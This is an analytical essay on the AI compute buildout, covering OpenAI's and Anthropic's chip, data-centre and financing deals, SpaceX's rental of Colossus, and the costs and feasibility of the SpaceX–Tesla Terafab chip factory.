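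Sam Altman told TSMC that it would take $7 trillion and many years to build 36 fabs and additional data centers, according to a New York Times report that a user copied to the forum SemiWiki. The semiconductor analyst Hutcheson, in *Sam Altman’s $7T play to save the semiconductor industry*, put that sum at about ten times the size of the whole chip industry and 300 times the cost of one very large fab. At about $23 billion a fab, which that comparison implies, 36 would cost roughly $840 billion, so most of the money was probably meant for data centers and power. At $50 billion a gigawatt, the other $6 trillion would pay for about 120 gigawatts.

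Altman pitched the idea to TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix on a tour of East Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC execs allegedly dismissed Sam Altman as ‘podcasting bro’*. One of the Times's sources said TSMC's executives gave him that nickname because they found the plan absurd. Officially, TSMC said it was open to talks but had no new investment to announce. GZERO Media quoted an expert who doubted that enough people knew how to run so many advanced fabs.

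Fortune's *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream* (2024) reports that Altman answered his critics by saying people could grind for the future or write Substack posts about why the effort would fail. In March 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had never said he was raising $7 trillion. That is compatible with the Times's account that he told TSMC what the plan would cost.

Nobody built the 36 fabs. TSMC could pay for new fabs itself, but it worried mainly that they might stand empty. OpenAI's later deals addressed this more directly, because OpenAI promised to use the chips.

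### What OpenAI signed instead

In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and other partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centers in the United States. At about $50 billion a gigawatt, that would pay for roughly 10 gigawatts. Eighteen months later, the project faced serious risks and its organizers still had to prove they could build it at near that scale, according to ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026).

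In practice, Stargate is a group of separate projects, and OpenAI doesn't have to own the hardware. At a site under construction in New Mexico, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Epoch AI projects that the site will have 5.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, about six times what Amazon's New Carlisle site has now. Oracle has to finance its part. EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026) reported that Oracle said on November 20, 2026 that it had fully funded its OpenAI contract through share sales, bond sales and vendor financing.

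OpenAI has since leased a larger site, as *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reported in August. A few weeks earlier, *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) described a possible Nvidia guarantee for what was probably the same campus. Even $250 billion would cover only about half the cost of 10 gigawatts with chips installed. Permits are another risk. According to *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (Radar Digital, 2026), OpenAI discussed changing its capacity expectations for 2027 after candidates who favor restrictions on data centers won in the November elections.

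OpenAI wants to design some of the chips for these sites. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would design accelerators and that Broadcom would help develop them and install 10 gigawatts of them by the end of 2029. The two companies already had agreements to develop and supply the chips, but they had signed only a term sheet (an outline of a deal before the final contract) to install the racks. By mid-2026, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, had told investors that there was a "contractual commitment" to deploy 1.3 of the 10 gigawatts in 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*.

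The first chip, Jalapeño, is for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. When OpenAI (2026) unveiled it in June, engineering samples were running models in the lab, and the first deployment was due by the end of the year. In September, Tan said that Broadcom had shipped Jalapeño chips in its third quarter and that they outperformed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell at inference (StatementDog, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*). Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) tested the chip in OpenAI's labs at the company's invitation and also rated it better than Blackwell in *OpenAI Jalapeño*. By then, however, Nvidia was moving on to Rubin.

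OpenAI says the chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when the designers hand the finished layout to the factory. Shan and colleagues date the start of design work to mid-2024, when OpenAI was still hiring the team. The two accounts probably use different starting points. For a company that wants more compute, the useful figure is the longer one, about two and a half years from the start of the program to the first planned deployment.

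OpenAI still has to compete for TSMC's capacity to make Jalapeño. According to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*, TSMC makes the chip on the same crowded 3-nanometer process as its main rivals. If Jalapeño needs as many 3-nanometer wafers per gigawatt as Patel estimates for Rubin, the 1.3 gigawatts would take about 72,000 wafers and the full 10 gigawatts about 550,000. The second figure equals about four months of TSMC's total 3-nanometer shipments at the late 2025 rate. Microsoft was expected to buy 40% of the chips, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference*.

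OpenAI also made large agreements with the established GPU designers. Tech Digest reported that in autumn 2025 AMD agreed to supply 6 gigawatts of chips, and Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI and supply at least 10 gigawatts. AMD signed a contract and gave OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, which OpenAI earns in stages as it deploys AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises. Nvidia signed only a letter of intent, which didn't oblige either company to finish the deal. In February 2026, Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in an OpenAI funding round instead.

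The memory agreements were even looser. In October 2025 Samsung and SK Hynix signed letters of intent with OpenAI that set a target of 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes 170,000 DRAM wafers, so the target would supply about 5 gigawatts a month, or more than 60 a year. None of OpenAI's other agreements comes close to that pace. The target is best read as a signal to memory makers to expand, though they had good reason to wait for firm orders.

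| OpenAI agreement | Size | How binding | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate | $500 billion, or roughly 10 GW | Separate contracts for each site | Sites under construction; Oracle says its contract is funded |
| SB Energy campus | 10 GW | Lease | Signed in August 2026 |
| Broadcom custom chip | 10 GW by the end of 2029 | Contract for 1.3 GW in 2027 | First chips shipped |
| AMD | 6 GW | Contract, with warrants | First gigawatt due to start in the second half of 2026 |
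| Nvidia | At least 10 GW | Letter of intent | Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion instead |
| Samsung and SK Hynix | 900,000 DRAM wafers a month | Letters of intent | No public firm order for that volume |

Adding up the gigawatts in this table could count the same gigawatt twice. Stargate and the SB Energy campus provide buildings and electricity, while the Broadcom, AMD and Nvidia agreements provide chips to put in those buildings.

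### How a supplier finances its customer

A young company can commit to buying a gigawatt of computing capacity much more easily than it can pay for it, and suppliers have started to help with the payment. Broadcom's first large deal of this kind was for Anthropic and covers more than 1 gigawatt of Google's TPUs.

The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged loans to a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own the TPUs Anthropic leases. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* lists two sets of senior notes, of $6 billion and $25 billion, and $4.5 billion of junior notes. The vehicle buys the TPUs, which Broadcom supplies, so Broadcom gets its money early. The chips go to sites owned by or affiliated with the cloud company Fluidstack, where Apollo expected installation to begin in mid-2026. The vehicle repays its lenders from Anthropic's rent. The parties reportedly meant to keep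 the debt off Anthropic's balance sheet.

*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports from other companies' filings that Broadcom also guarantees $29 billion of the roughly $35 billion loan. Augment describes this as residual-value support, which means that Broadcom makes up the difference if the chips are worth less than the lenders expected. Suppose Anthropic stopped paying when the vehicle still owed $20 billion to senior lenders and $4 billion to junior ones, and the used chips sold for $12 billion. Broadcom would then owe the senior lenders up to $8 billion, and the junior lenders would probably get nothing.

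Unlike that deal, Amazon's gives it a stake in Anthropic. In April 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain milestones, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years, according to InterCapital. Anthropic gets to use Amazon's Trainium chips, and some of Amazon's investment comes back to it as payment for them. Even if Anthropic spent the entire $25 billion at Amazon, that would cover less than a quarter of its commitment. The rest has to come from other investors or from people who pay to use Claude.

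Deals like these can make demand look stronger than it is. Broadcom sells the chips now but keeps much of the risk that the final user can't pay for them. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom would lose new orders just as its guarantees came due, and used chips would be cheap when lenders needed to sell them. The case for the deals is that somebody has to carry this risk, and Broadcom is better placed than most because it knows what its chips can do and which other customers might want them. Its guarantee also lets a company as young as Anthropic borrow on better terms.

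Anthropic's revenue from customers is a fair test of the objection that suppliers were mainly paying for their own sales. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, in preparation for selling shares to the public. In the second quarter it took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), which makes it unlikely that the objection is right. These figures are weaker evidence about the much larger contracts that start in 2027 and later, because Anthropic must pay for those for years while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The financing moves some of the risk to Broadcom's shareholders and to the people whose money Apollo and Blackstone invest, but it doesn't reduce the total risk and may increase it if easier credit leads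 developers to order more.

Broadcom intends to repeat the arrangement on a far larger scale. Its finance chief said the partnership would support more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. At $35 billion a gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost $700 billion, and Broadcom would struggle to guarantee four-fifths of that. In October, 金融界's *AI基建融资潮再添一例！博通((AVGO.US)为OpenAI芯片项目筹划逾500亿美元融资* (2026) reported that Broadcom was arranging more than $50 billion in financing for OpenAI's chip. At the same cost per gigawatt, this would pay for about 1.4 gigawatts, close to the 1.3 OpenAI has contracted for 2027.

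### Anthropic's many contracts

Anthropic signed many separate contracts, often in a hurry, rather than making a single announcement on the scale of Stargate. Demand for its products Claude Code and Cowork surprised the company in 2026, and it scrambled for capacity, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Users noticed the shortage. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, describes how Anthropic counted peak-hour use more heavily against subscribers' limits.

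| Supplier | Chips | Size | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Trainium | Up to 5 GW; over $100 billion | Ten years |
| Google and Broadcom | TPU | 5 GW | From 2027 |
| Microsoft | Microsoft's Azure cloud | $30 billion | Announced in November 2025 |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Through 2029, with an early exit |
| Volta, a cloud startup | Nvidia Vera Rubin | 133 MW; $10 billion | Six years |

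InterCapital puts the Google figure at about 3.5 gigawatts, while Broadcom's Tan and Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* both put it at 5. Tan is the better source because his company supplies the chips.

Estimates of the total also differ. Forlini puts Anthropic's commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts them at roughly $800 billion, compared with the $131 billion the company has on hand. Adding the SpaceX deals and $125.2 billion of new data center leases to Forlini's total would roughly close the gap, so the two writers probably counted different things. Which total is better depends on whether the question is what Anthropic may spend or what it must pay, since it isn't obliged to pay most of the SpaceX money.

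Anthropic can use so many suppliers because it has spent years developing software that assigns its work to different kinds of chips. It runs models on Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs. This flexibility helps in a shortage because the company can use whichever chips are available. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell their own AI products, and Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers might serve their own needs first.

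Anthropic is therefore trying to rely less on the three cloud companies and reduce their influence. Under a program called Anthropic Direct, which began around the end of September 2026, outside partners find the land, power and buildings and run the data centers, and Anthropic leases the compute. The $125.2 billion of five-year leases are part of this program. Two of the three cloud companies, Google and Amazon, may help finance it along with Broadcom. The financing could total up to $77 billion, including $42 billion from Broadcom.

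### Renting Colossus

The fastest new capacity came from a competitor, SpaceX, which gained two large data centers in Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, when it merged with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026. Colossus 1 had a mix of GPU generations, which made it hard to train xAI's Grok models there, according to 虎嗅网's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026). *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX also had trouble with delays when it linked the site to its other data centers. xAI moved its training to Colossus 2, which left many chips at Colossus 1 idle.

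A mixture of chips is probably less of a problem for a tenant that mostly serves users, because a user's request can run on a few chips of the same kind, while training one large model ties many thousands of chips together. In May Anthropic agreed to rent most of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, which brought idle chips into use. It agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower rate in the first two months. WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year* reports that Anthropic confirmed the figures, which come to $15 billion a year.

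The exit terms make this contract unlike Anthropic's others. After the first six months, Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), which cites Reuters. Rent over the notice period would be about $3.75 billion at the original rate. The maximum value of the deals has grown from about $45 billion in May to $84.5 billion in September and $120.5 billion in October. The flexibility may also be a risk for Anthropic, because Musk has called the rental a short-term arrangement and said he might take the capacity back.

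Google also rents quickly available capacity from SpaceX. It pays $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and related equipment, or around $11.50 per GPU-hour. If these are Blackwell GPUs, the rent is $50 billion to $60 billion a year per gigawatt. *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported Anthropic's deal with Volta in August. That deal comes to about $12.5 billion a year per gigawatt, based on the 133 megawatts that Forkast gives for the site in Norway. The comparison is rough because the two contracts may cover different services, but a buyer that needs chips within months appears to pay several times the price of a long contract.

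By November, more than half of SpaceX's revenue came from renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Musk warned his engineers that they could be fired for wasting GPUs, since each one could be rented out. He also warned that renting out compute might be more profitable than developing new AI. As long as renting is more profitable, SpaceX has little reason to stop supplying the two companies.

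### Anthropic's own chip

Anthropic is following OpenAI into chip design. *Anthropic builds in-house chip design team* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that the company is building the team because it can't get enough processors. The first product will be an inference chip that Anthropic designs with a partner, according to *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (Martindale, 2026). Anthropic has announced no factory. Samsung would reportedly make the chip on its 2-nanometer process, though *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer* (Zafar, 2026) relies on unnamed sources. OpenAI disclosed a chip partnership with Samsung in September, and Broadcom's shares fell on the news, but *OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that it isn't clear that Samsung has taken any work from Broadcom.

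A chip made in Samsung's fabs would not need TSMC's capacity, so it could add to the supply of AI logic wafers, which Jalapeño cannot do while TSMC's 3-nanometer lines are full. The Samsung-made chip would still need memory, which is also scarce. If Anthropic's program takes as long as OpenAI's did, a team that started in mid-2026 would have chips in data centers around the end of 2028.

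## Terafab, the chip factory planned by SpaceX and Tesla

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, which design chips for other companies to make, SpaceX and Tesla also want to own the factory. Their joint venture, Terafab, plans to make and package processors and memory in Texas, mainly for Tesla's cars and robots and for data centers that SpaceX hopes to put in orbit. Elon Musk, who runs both companies, wants Terafab to produce one terawatt of AI compute a year, meaning enough new chips to draw 1,000 gigawatts when they run. He puts the world's current output at about 20 gigawatts a year.

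### From the announcement to a date

Musk announced Terafab in March 2026, after criticizing chipmakers for expanding too slowly. He planned two chip factories in Austin, according to Manufacturing Dive (2026). Intel joined on April 7, when its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, posted that Intel's ability to design, make and package chips would help Terafab reach its one-terawatt goal (McLaughlin, 2026, *Intel to Join SpaceX, xAI, and Tesla’s Terafab Project in Texas*). Tesla also broke ground in April on a research fab beside its Austin car factory, according to Manufacturing Today's *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (2026).

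Austin had too little land for mass production, so the companies looked to Grimes County, northwest of Houston. On August 6 the governor of Texas announced a first phase there costing more than $16.8 billion. The companies plan a finished site of 100 million square feet, which Hong (2026) says is more than five times the size of the world's largest building. They expect to use 14A, Intel's next manufacturing node, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*.

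On October 20, Musk told SpaceX's investors that Terafab aimed for volume production by the third quarter of 2028, though he put "big error bars" on this target, according to *SpaceX and Tesla’s Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says* (Cherney, 2026). A day later, he told Tesla's investors that the goal was volume production of some kind of useful chip, according to the Chinese news report *马斯克：Terafab自研芯片工厂项目进展迅速* (东方财富网, 2026). A chip much simpler than an advanced AI processor could meet that goal.

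Before then, the Austin research fab has to start up its equipment in the first half of 2027 and make a test chip in May or June. The test chip will contain SRAM, the fast memory built into processors. Chipmakers like to begin with SRAM because its cells repeat in a regular grid, so engineers can use a failed cell's position to find the defect on the chip.

A working test chip would show that the fab can process wafers, but probably not that it can make 14A processors. The first EUV machine should arrive only in mid-2027 and could sit idle while workers finish the building, according to Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027*. Unless another EUV machine arrives sooner, the test chip will have to use older lithography.

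Leading-edge logic fabs in the United States can take three years or more to build. The schedule for Terafab allows about two years from the August announcement. Musk has missed many of his own deadlines, and he claimed only that production in late 2028 was "at least in the set of possible outcomes."

### What the budgets cover

At least four budgets for Terafab are in circulation, and they describe different amounts of construction.

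| Budget | Origin | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| More than $16.8 billion | Office of the Texas Governor, August | First phase in Grimes County |
| $20–25 billion | Reports of the March announcement | Initial investment, when the plan was still for Austin |
| $55 billion | Grimes County notice, May | Initial spending on the Grimes County plant |
| $119 billion | The same notice | The plant with additional phases |

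The $16.8 billion comes from the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026), and the two county figures come from a public notice about property tax relief. The $16.8 billion and the $55 billion both describe the start of the project. They most likely differ because the state counted only the first stage of construction, while the county included several years of spending, since tax agreements run for a long time. Texas is contributing a $30 million grant, less than 0.2% of the cost of the first phase, and school districts near the site have agreed to tax incentives that are probably worth more than the grant.

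Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab* estimates that a 2-nanometer-class logic fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month costs $25 billion to $35 billion. At the midpoint of that range, $16.8 billion would buy capacity for about 11,000 wafers a month, leaving nothing for memory. The state's figure of 3,000 jobs also suggests a single fab, since TSMC employs about that many people at its first Arizona fab.

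A $30 billion fab running at full capacity and making 240,000 wafers a year would have to recover $25,000 per wafer, before operating costs, to pay back its construction cost in five years. That is more than TSMC's estimated price for a 3-nanometer wafer.

Expensive wafers alone wouldn't ruin the project. Logic wafers are such a small part of a data center's cost that tripling their price would add only about 5% to the cost of a gigawatt of Rubin systems, which a company that can't get wafers elsewhere could easily accept. An underused fab is a greater danger. Jon Peddie Research warns that Terafab needs to run near capacity from its opening in 2028 because chipmaking equipment ages quickly, and notes that the first phase alone costs more than four times Tesla's annual profit.

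### Logic, memory and packaging on one site

Terafab would make, package and test processors and memory on one site, and produce its own photomasks there. SpaceX and Tesla hope to cut the chip design cycle from between six and nine months to a few weeks, according to *曝马斯克 Terafab 晶圆厂拟向阿斯麦下达 400 亿美元订单* (吴, 2026).

The companies expect to learn faster on one site because chipmakers learn by repeatedly making a chip, testing it, tracing its faults to a design error or a manufacturing step, and changing something. With several companies involved, each round includes waiting for a mask, a place on the production line, and test results that a supplier may not want to share. On one site, the same engineers could trace a faulty chip from the finished package back to its wafer.

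But fabrication itself takes up much of the cycle. A common rule of thumb is about a day per mask layer, so a chip with 70 masks takes around ten weeks even if the mask shop is next door. Engineers can save time by pushing urgent wafers ahead of others. They can also hold some wafers back after the transistors are finished and change only the wiring above them, and that kind of revision could plausibly take a few weeks. A completely new processor would take longer.

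Terafab's main advantage may be control over its production schedule. TSMC has to weigh one customer's experiments against another customer's orders, while Terafab could decide for itself to interrupt production for a test. Each interruption would reduce output, though, so an owner that needs a full fab to cover its costs couldn't do this often.

Making logic and memory at one site would still require different processes and largely separate production lines, and a delay in either product could hold up the other. If Terafab's memory were late, the factory would have processors but no HBM to package with them, unless SpaceX and Tesla bought some from the companies they were trying to do without.

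### What Intel's license saves

Developing a leading-edge process takes more than five years, according to Tom's Hardware. Engineers choose a transistor design and materials, then work out hundreds of manufacturing steps that affect one another. They combine the steps into a complete process in a development fab, write the design kit for chip designers, and move the process to a high-volume factory. In March, Tom's Hardware thought Terafab could license little beyond the transistor design and would not make chips with its own technology until the 2030s.

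Intel's 14A could remove most of that work. Jon Peddie Research describes the deal as a license for the node, and says Intel will also help design the packaging but won't run the factory. If the license includes the full sequence of steps and machine settings, Terafab would start near the last stage. Intel has long moved new processes between its own fabs by copying the equipment and settings as exactly as possible, and could presumably do something similar for Terafab. But Cherney noted that, as late as October, the companies had not revealed how they would work together in practice.

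GlobalFoundries licensed Samsung's 14-nanometer process in April 2014, and the first AMD graphics chips it made with that process went on sale in mid-2016. This took about two years even though GlobalFoundries already had a running fab and experienced staff. Terafab had neither when Intel joined, and its planned schedule is about as long.

Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 to make 2-nanometer chips, is a closer comparison to Terafab because it also started from nothing. It licensed a transistor design from IBM. By July 2026 it had EUV machines running and a prototype, but no committed volume customer, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). It plans to start production in 2027, five years after its founding. Terafab has a more complete process to copy and owners who want its chips, so it might go faster, but starting production in less than half that time would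 be extraordinary.

A license also doesn't supply machines. Terafab has told ASML that it may need up to 100 EUV machines by 2030, according to a report by The Information relayed in *400亿美元大单！马斯克旗下Terafab考虑向ASML采购光刻机* (张, 2026). At $400 million each, 100 machines would cost $40 billion, more than twice the budget for the first phase. ASML had included almost none of this possible demand in its forecasts. When an analyst asked in October whether SpaceX had ordered any EUV machines, Musk didn't answer directly but thanked ASML and other suppliers for speeding up deliveries.

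Terafab would be ordering late from ASML, whose customers already face two years of shortage and are eager to reserve machines for 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*). In June ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, called projects like Terafab an opportunity, provided that ASML first made sure its supply chain could support them (李, 2026, *ASML產能壓力浮現、Terafab龐大設備需求牽動AI晶片市場布局*). Terafab would also have to obtain many tools besides EUV machines. A 3-nanometer fab of ordinary size needs 80 to 100 lithography machines of all kinds and hundreds of tools for etching and adding material. In early November Terafab's buyers visited Japan and asked some toolmakers to deliver within months.

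Once the machines are running, Terafab has to raise its yield, the share of chips that work. Engineers often estimate yield with the formula Y = e^(−AD), where A is the area of a chip in square centimeters and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimeter. Tesla's next processor, AI5, covers about half a reticle, or 4.3 square centimeters. With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, about what a mature process might have, 65% of these chips would work. With 0.5 defects, only 12% would. For a GPU die that fills the reticle, the yield would fall from 42% to about 1%. Designers can save some faulty chips by including spare circuits, but a new manufacturer still has good reason to start with smaller chips.

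Terafab needs experienced people to find those defects. According to *Musk's Terafab Scores 18 Year Intel Veteran As Foundry Manager* (Zafar, 2026), it has hired Gary Jiang, who spent 18 years at Intel and ran fabs in Arizona. It will probably need many more people, since even TSMC had to send 500 extra workers from Taiwan to finish its first Arizona fab. If Terafab hires many of them from Intel, it could slow down Intel, whose process it is copying.

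Memory may be the largest gap. Intel's 14A is a process for logic chips, and Intel stopped making DRAM in 1985. Terafab still needs a design for the memory cells, a process for making them and a way to stack the memory chips into HBM with acceptable yields. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have this knowledge, but any of them that shared it would be helping a future competitor.

### Intel as a factory for AI chips

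In July 2025, Intel warned investors that it might pause or cancel its 14A node if it couldn't win a large outside order. A month later, the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the company for $8.9 billion, most of it from grants that Intel had been awarded but not yet paid. The government already wanted advanced chips made in the US. The stake also gives it a financial reason to want 14A to succeed, but doesn't commit it to paying for Terafab.

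Intel has since made progress with the lithography that 14A depends on. Standard EUV machines have a numerical aperture of 0.33, and ASML's newer High-NA machines raise it to 0.55. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The smallest feature a machine can print is proportional to the wavelength divided by this number, so High-NA machines can print features about 40% smaller in one exposure. *Intel qualifies High-NA EUV for Panther Lake* (Chen, 2026) reported that ASML confirmed in July 2026 that Intel was the first company to ship a high-volume logic product made with High-NA, the laptop processor Panther Lake. By September, Intel had run a million wafers through High-NA machines, about three-quarters of the world total, according to *Intel says it has already passed a million High-NA EUV wafers* (Amir, 2026).

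That is good evidence that the machines work and that Intel can use them, but weaker evidence about 14A, because Panther Lake uses the previous node, 18A. Intel plans to use High-NA in high-volume manufacturing in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*. Terafab's staff would therefore be learning to run 14A at about the same time as Intel and could not copy a process that Intel had already used in production for years.

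High-NA also has a drawback for AI chips. It prints only half the usual area in one exposure, so the largest GPU dies would have to be split into smaller ones or printed in two carefully joined halves. A chip the size of AI5 would just about fit in one exposure.

Tesla and Terafab are considering having Intel make Tesla's AI5 chip in Intel's own fabs if Terafab falls behind schedule, according to 张. Tesla designed AI5 for TSMC and Samsung to make, and Samsung has begun trial production in Taylor, Texas. Tesla would have to start adapting the chip's layout for Intel well before it knew whether Terafab was late.

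Instead of building Terafab, Musk could pay Intel to finish and expand its own factories. Intel is already installing production tools in a new Arizona fab, has another site in Ohio, and employs trained staff. Musk would probably object that Intel would expand too cautiously, for the same reasons as TSMC, and would share the output with other customers. Terafab discussed working with TSMC in October, but Musk later said Terafab was committed to running the factory itself.

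Intel's own fabs are a nearer prospect for AI developers than Terafab. They could add advanced logic capacity outside TSMC whether or not Terafab succeeds, and Google and Amazon already use Intel's packaging. But Intel and Terafab both buy lithography scanners from ASML, so a scanner that goes to one isn't available to the other.

### Testing the terawatt

The goal of a terawatt of compute a year specifies how much electrical power the chips would use, but not how much useful calculation they would do. The United States uses an average of just under half a terawatt of electricity, and the chips Terafab would make in one year at full scale would need about twice that. This power demand is one reason SpaceX wants to put the chips in orbit and run them on solar power.

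Terafab would need 1,000 times Patel's wafer counts for one gigawatt of Rubin. The research firm Bernstein made a separate estimate based largely on Rubin Ultra, a later Nvidia system. Terafab's own long-term target became public in November. According to 金融界's *马斯克Terafab的疯狂计划* (2026), which relays a Nikkei report, Terafab had told Japanese toolmakers that it aimed to make a million wafers a month after 2032, about 700,000 for memory and more than 300,000 for logic.

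| Wafers per year | 1 TW at Patel's ratios | 1 TW in Bernstein's estimate | Terafab's target after 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 61 million | 25.1 million | At least 3.6 million |
| Memory | 170 million | 15.8 million (HBM only) | 8.4 million |

The two estimates of memory differ more than tenfold. Bernstein counted only HBM, while Patel's figure may include the servers' ordinary memory, and the two probably made different assumptions about yield. Terafab's plan has 2.3 memory wafers for each logic wafer. Patel's ratio is 2.8 and Bernstein's is 0.6, so Terafab's planners seem to expect a ratio closer to Patel's.

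Both estimates put the November target far below Musk's goal of a terawatt a year. At Patel's ratios, Terafab would make enough memory for about 49 gigawatts a year and enough logic for 59. At Bernstein's ratios, logic would limit output to about 143 gigawatts. The target is therefore about 5% to 14% of Musk's goal, unless Terafab's chips draw much more power for their size than Nvidia's do. Even so, Terafab's logic output would be more than twice the number of 3-nanometer wafers TSMC shipped in late 2025, and its total output would be 40 times the planned capacity of Rapidus's new fab.

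The November target would also cost more than the published budgets. At Tom's Hardware's prices, 300,000 logic wafers a month would take 15 fabs costing about $450 billion, and 700,000 memory wafers a month would take about five more costing about $90 billion. The total is about $540 billion before packaging, more than four times the $119 billion in the county notice.

Bernstein estimated that the full terawatt would cost about $5 trillion. It started with the power draw of Nvidia's racks, from 120 kilowatts for Rubin to 600 for Rubin Ultra, and calculated how many would draw a terawatt in total. It then converted the racks into chips and wafers, assuming about 825 square millimeters for a GPU die and 800 for a CPU. Assuming each fab starts 50,000 wafers a month and costs $35 billion, it calculated that 142 to 358 fabs would be needed.

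Bernstein called its estimate "a very rough back-of-the-envelope wafer capacity calculation," according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab semiconductor project could cost $5 trillion, Bernstein claims*. The published numbers don't fit together well. At $35 billion per fab, the $5 trillion figure matches only the low end of the range, 142 fabs, while the high end, 358 fabs, would cost $12.5 trillion. The estimate's 41 million wafers would fill only 68 fabs of the assumed size. Bernstein may have allowed for other losses, or the figures may come from different scenarios.

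Tom's Hardware also objected to the fab sizes and redid the calculation with smaller logic fabs and larger memory fabs. It estimated that the terawatt would take 105 logic fabs with perfect yield, or 126 with 80% yield, plus about 12 memory fabs. The total cost, including packaging, was more than $4 trillion. (Dividing 105 by 0.8 gives 131 fabs, but Bernstein's wafer counts already included some allowance for yield, so the adjustment may be too large anyway.) Patel's ratios and the same fab prices would give about $9.5 trillion. The cost is uncertain by a factor of two or more, but every estimate is in the trillions of dollars.

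The supply of fabs, lithography machines and workers would limit Terafab more than money would. Han (2026), in *89 fabs by 2030, 50 more by 2035*, reports that SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, counts nearly 89 fabs planned or under construction worldwide for 2026–2030. Terafab would need more new fabs than the rest of the industry combined. Tom's Hardware calculates that the logic fabs would need 12,600 lithography machines, which would take ASML 70 years to make at its 2025 rate. It estimates a staff of more than 300,000, though its own assumption of 1,500 people in each of about 150 fabs gives 225,000. Even the lower figure is well over twice TSMC's workforce.

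A user called spooh_ argued in the comments under Tom's Hardware's article that Bernstein had worked out how TSMC would make Nvidia's chips, whereas Terafab would make only a few designs for its owners and could try methods that a foundry with many customers can't. The argument has some merit because engineers at a factory with two products have less to learn than those at one with hundreds. But even if specialization halved the number of fabs, Terafab would still need dozens, and it would still have to get the machines from ASML.

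### What a smaller factory could do

The more sensible defense of Terafab is that it could be worthwhile without reaching a terawatt. Tom's Hardware considers the full plan unrealistic but doesn't object to a factory that makes some of the chips Musk's companies use. One logic fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month could make the logic chips for about four gigawatts of Rubin-class systems a year, a fifth of what Musk says the world produces now. Even one successful fab would therefore matter if it made chips for data centers.

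Terafab plans to start with inference processors for Tesla's Optimus robots and Cybercab taxis, and higher-power chips for SpaceX's orbital data centers. I-Connect007 also lists SpaceX's satellites as a use. The Grimes County site may have a separate plant for each kind of chip, according to CommercialSearch's *SpaceX JV Eyes New Texas Site for $55B Manufacturing Project*.

Tesla's cars would not use enough chips to fill one fab. About 130 chips the size of AI5 fit on a wafer, and at a 65% yield about 85 would work. Tesla sold around 1.65 million cars in 2025. With one chip in each, they would need about 1,600 wafers a month, or 8% of a 20,000-wafer fab. To use the rest, Tesla would have to make nearly 20 million robots a year, or SpaceX would have to launch data centers on a scale nobody has attempted. Terafab's owners may be right that they can use every chip, but because both businesses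 are still at an early stage, they are a less reliable customer base than TSMC's.

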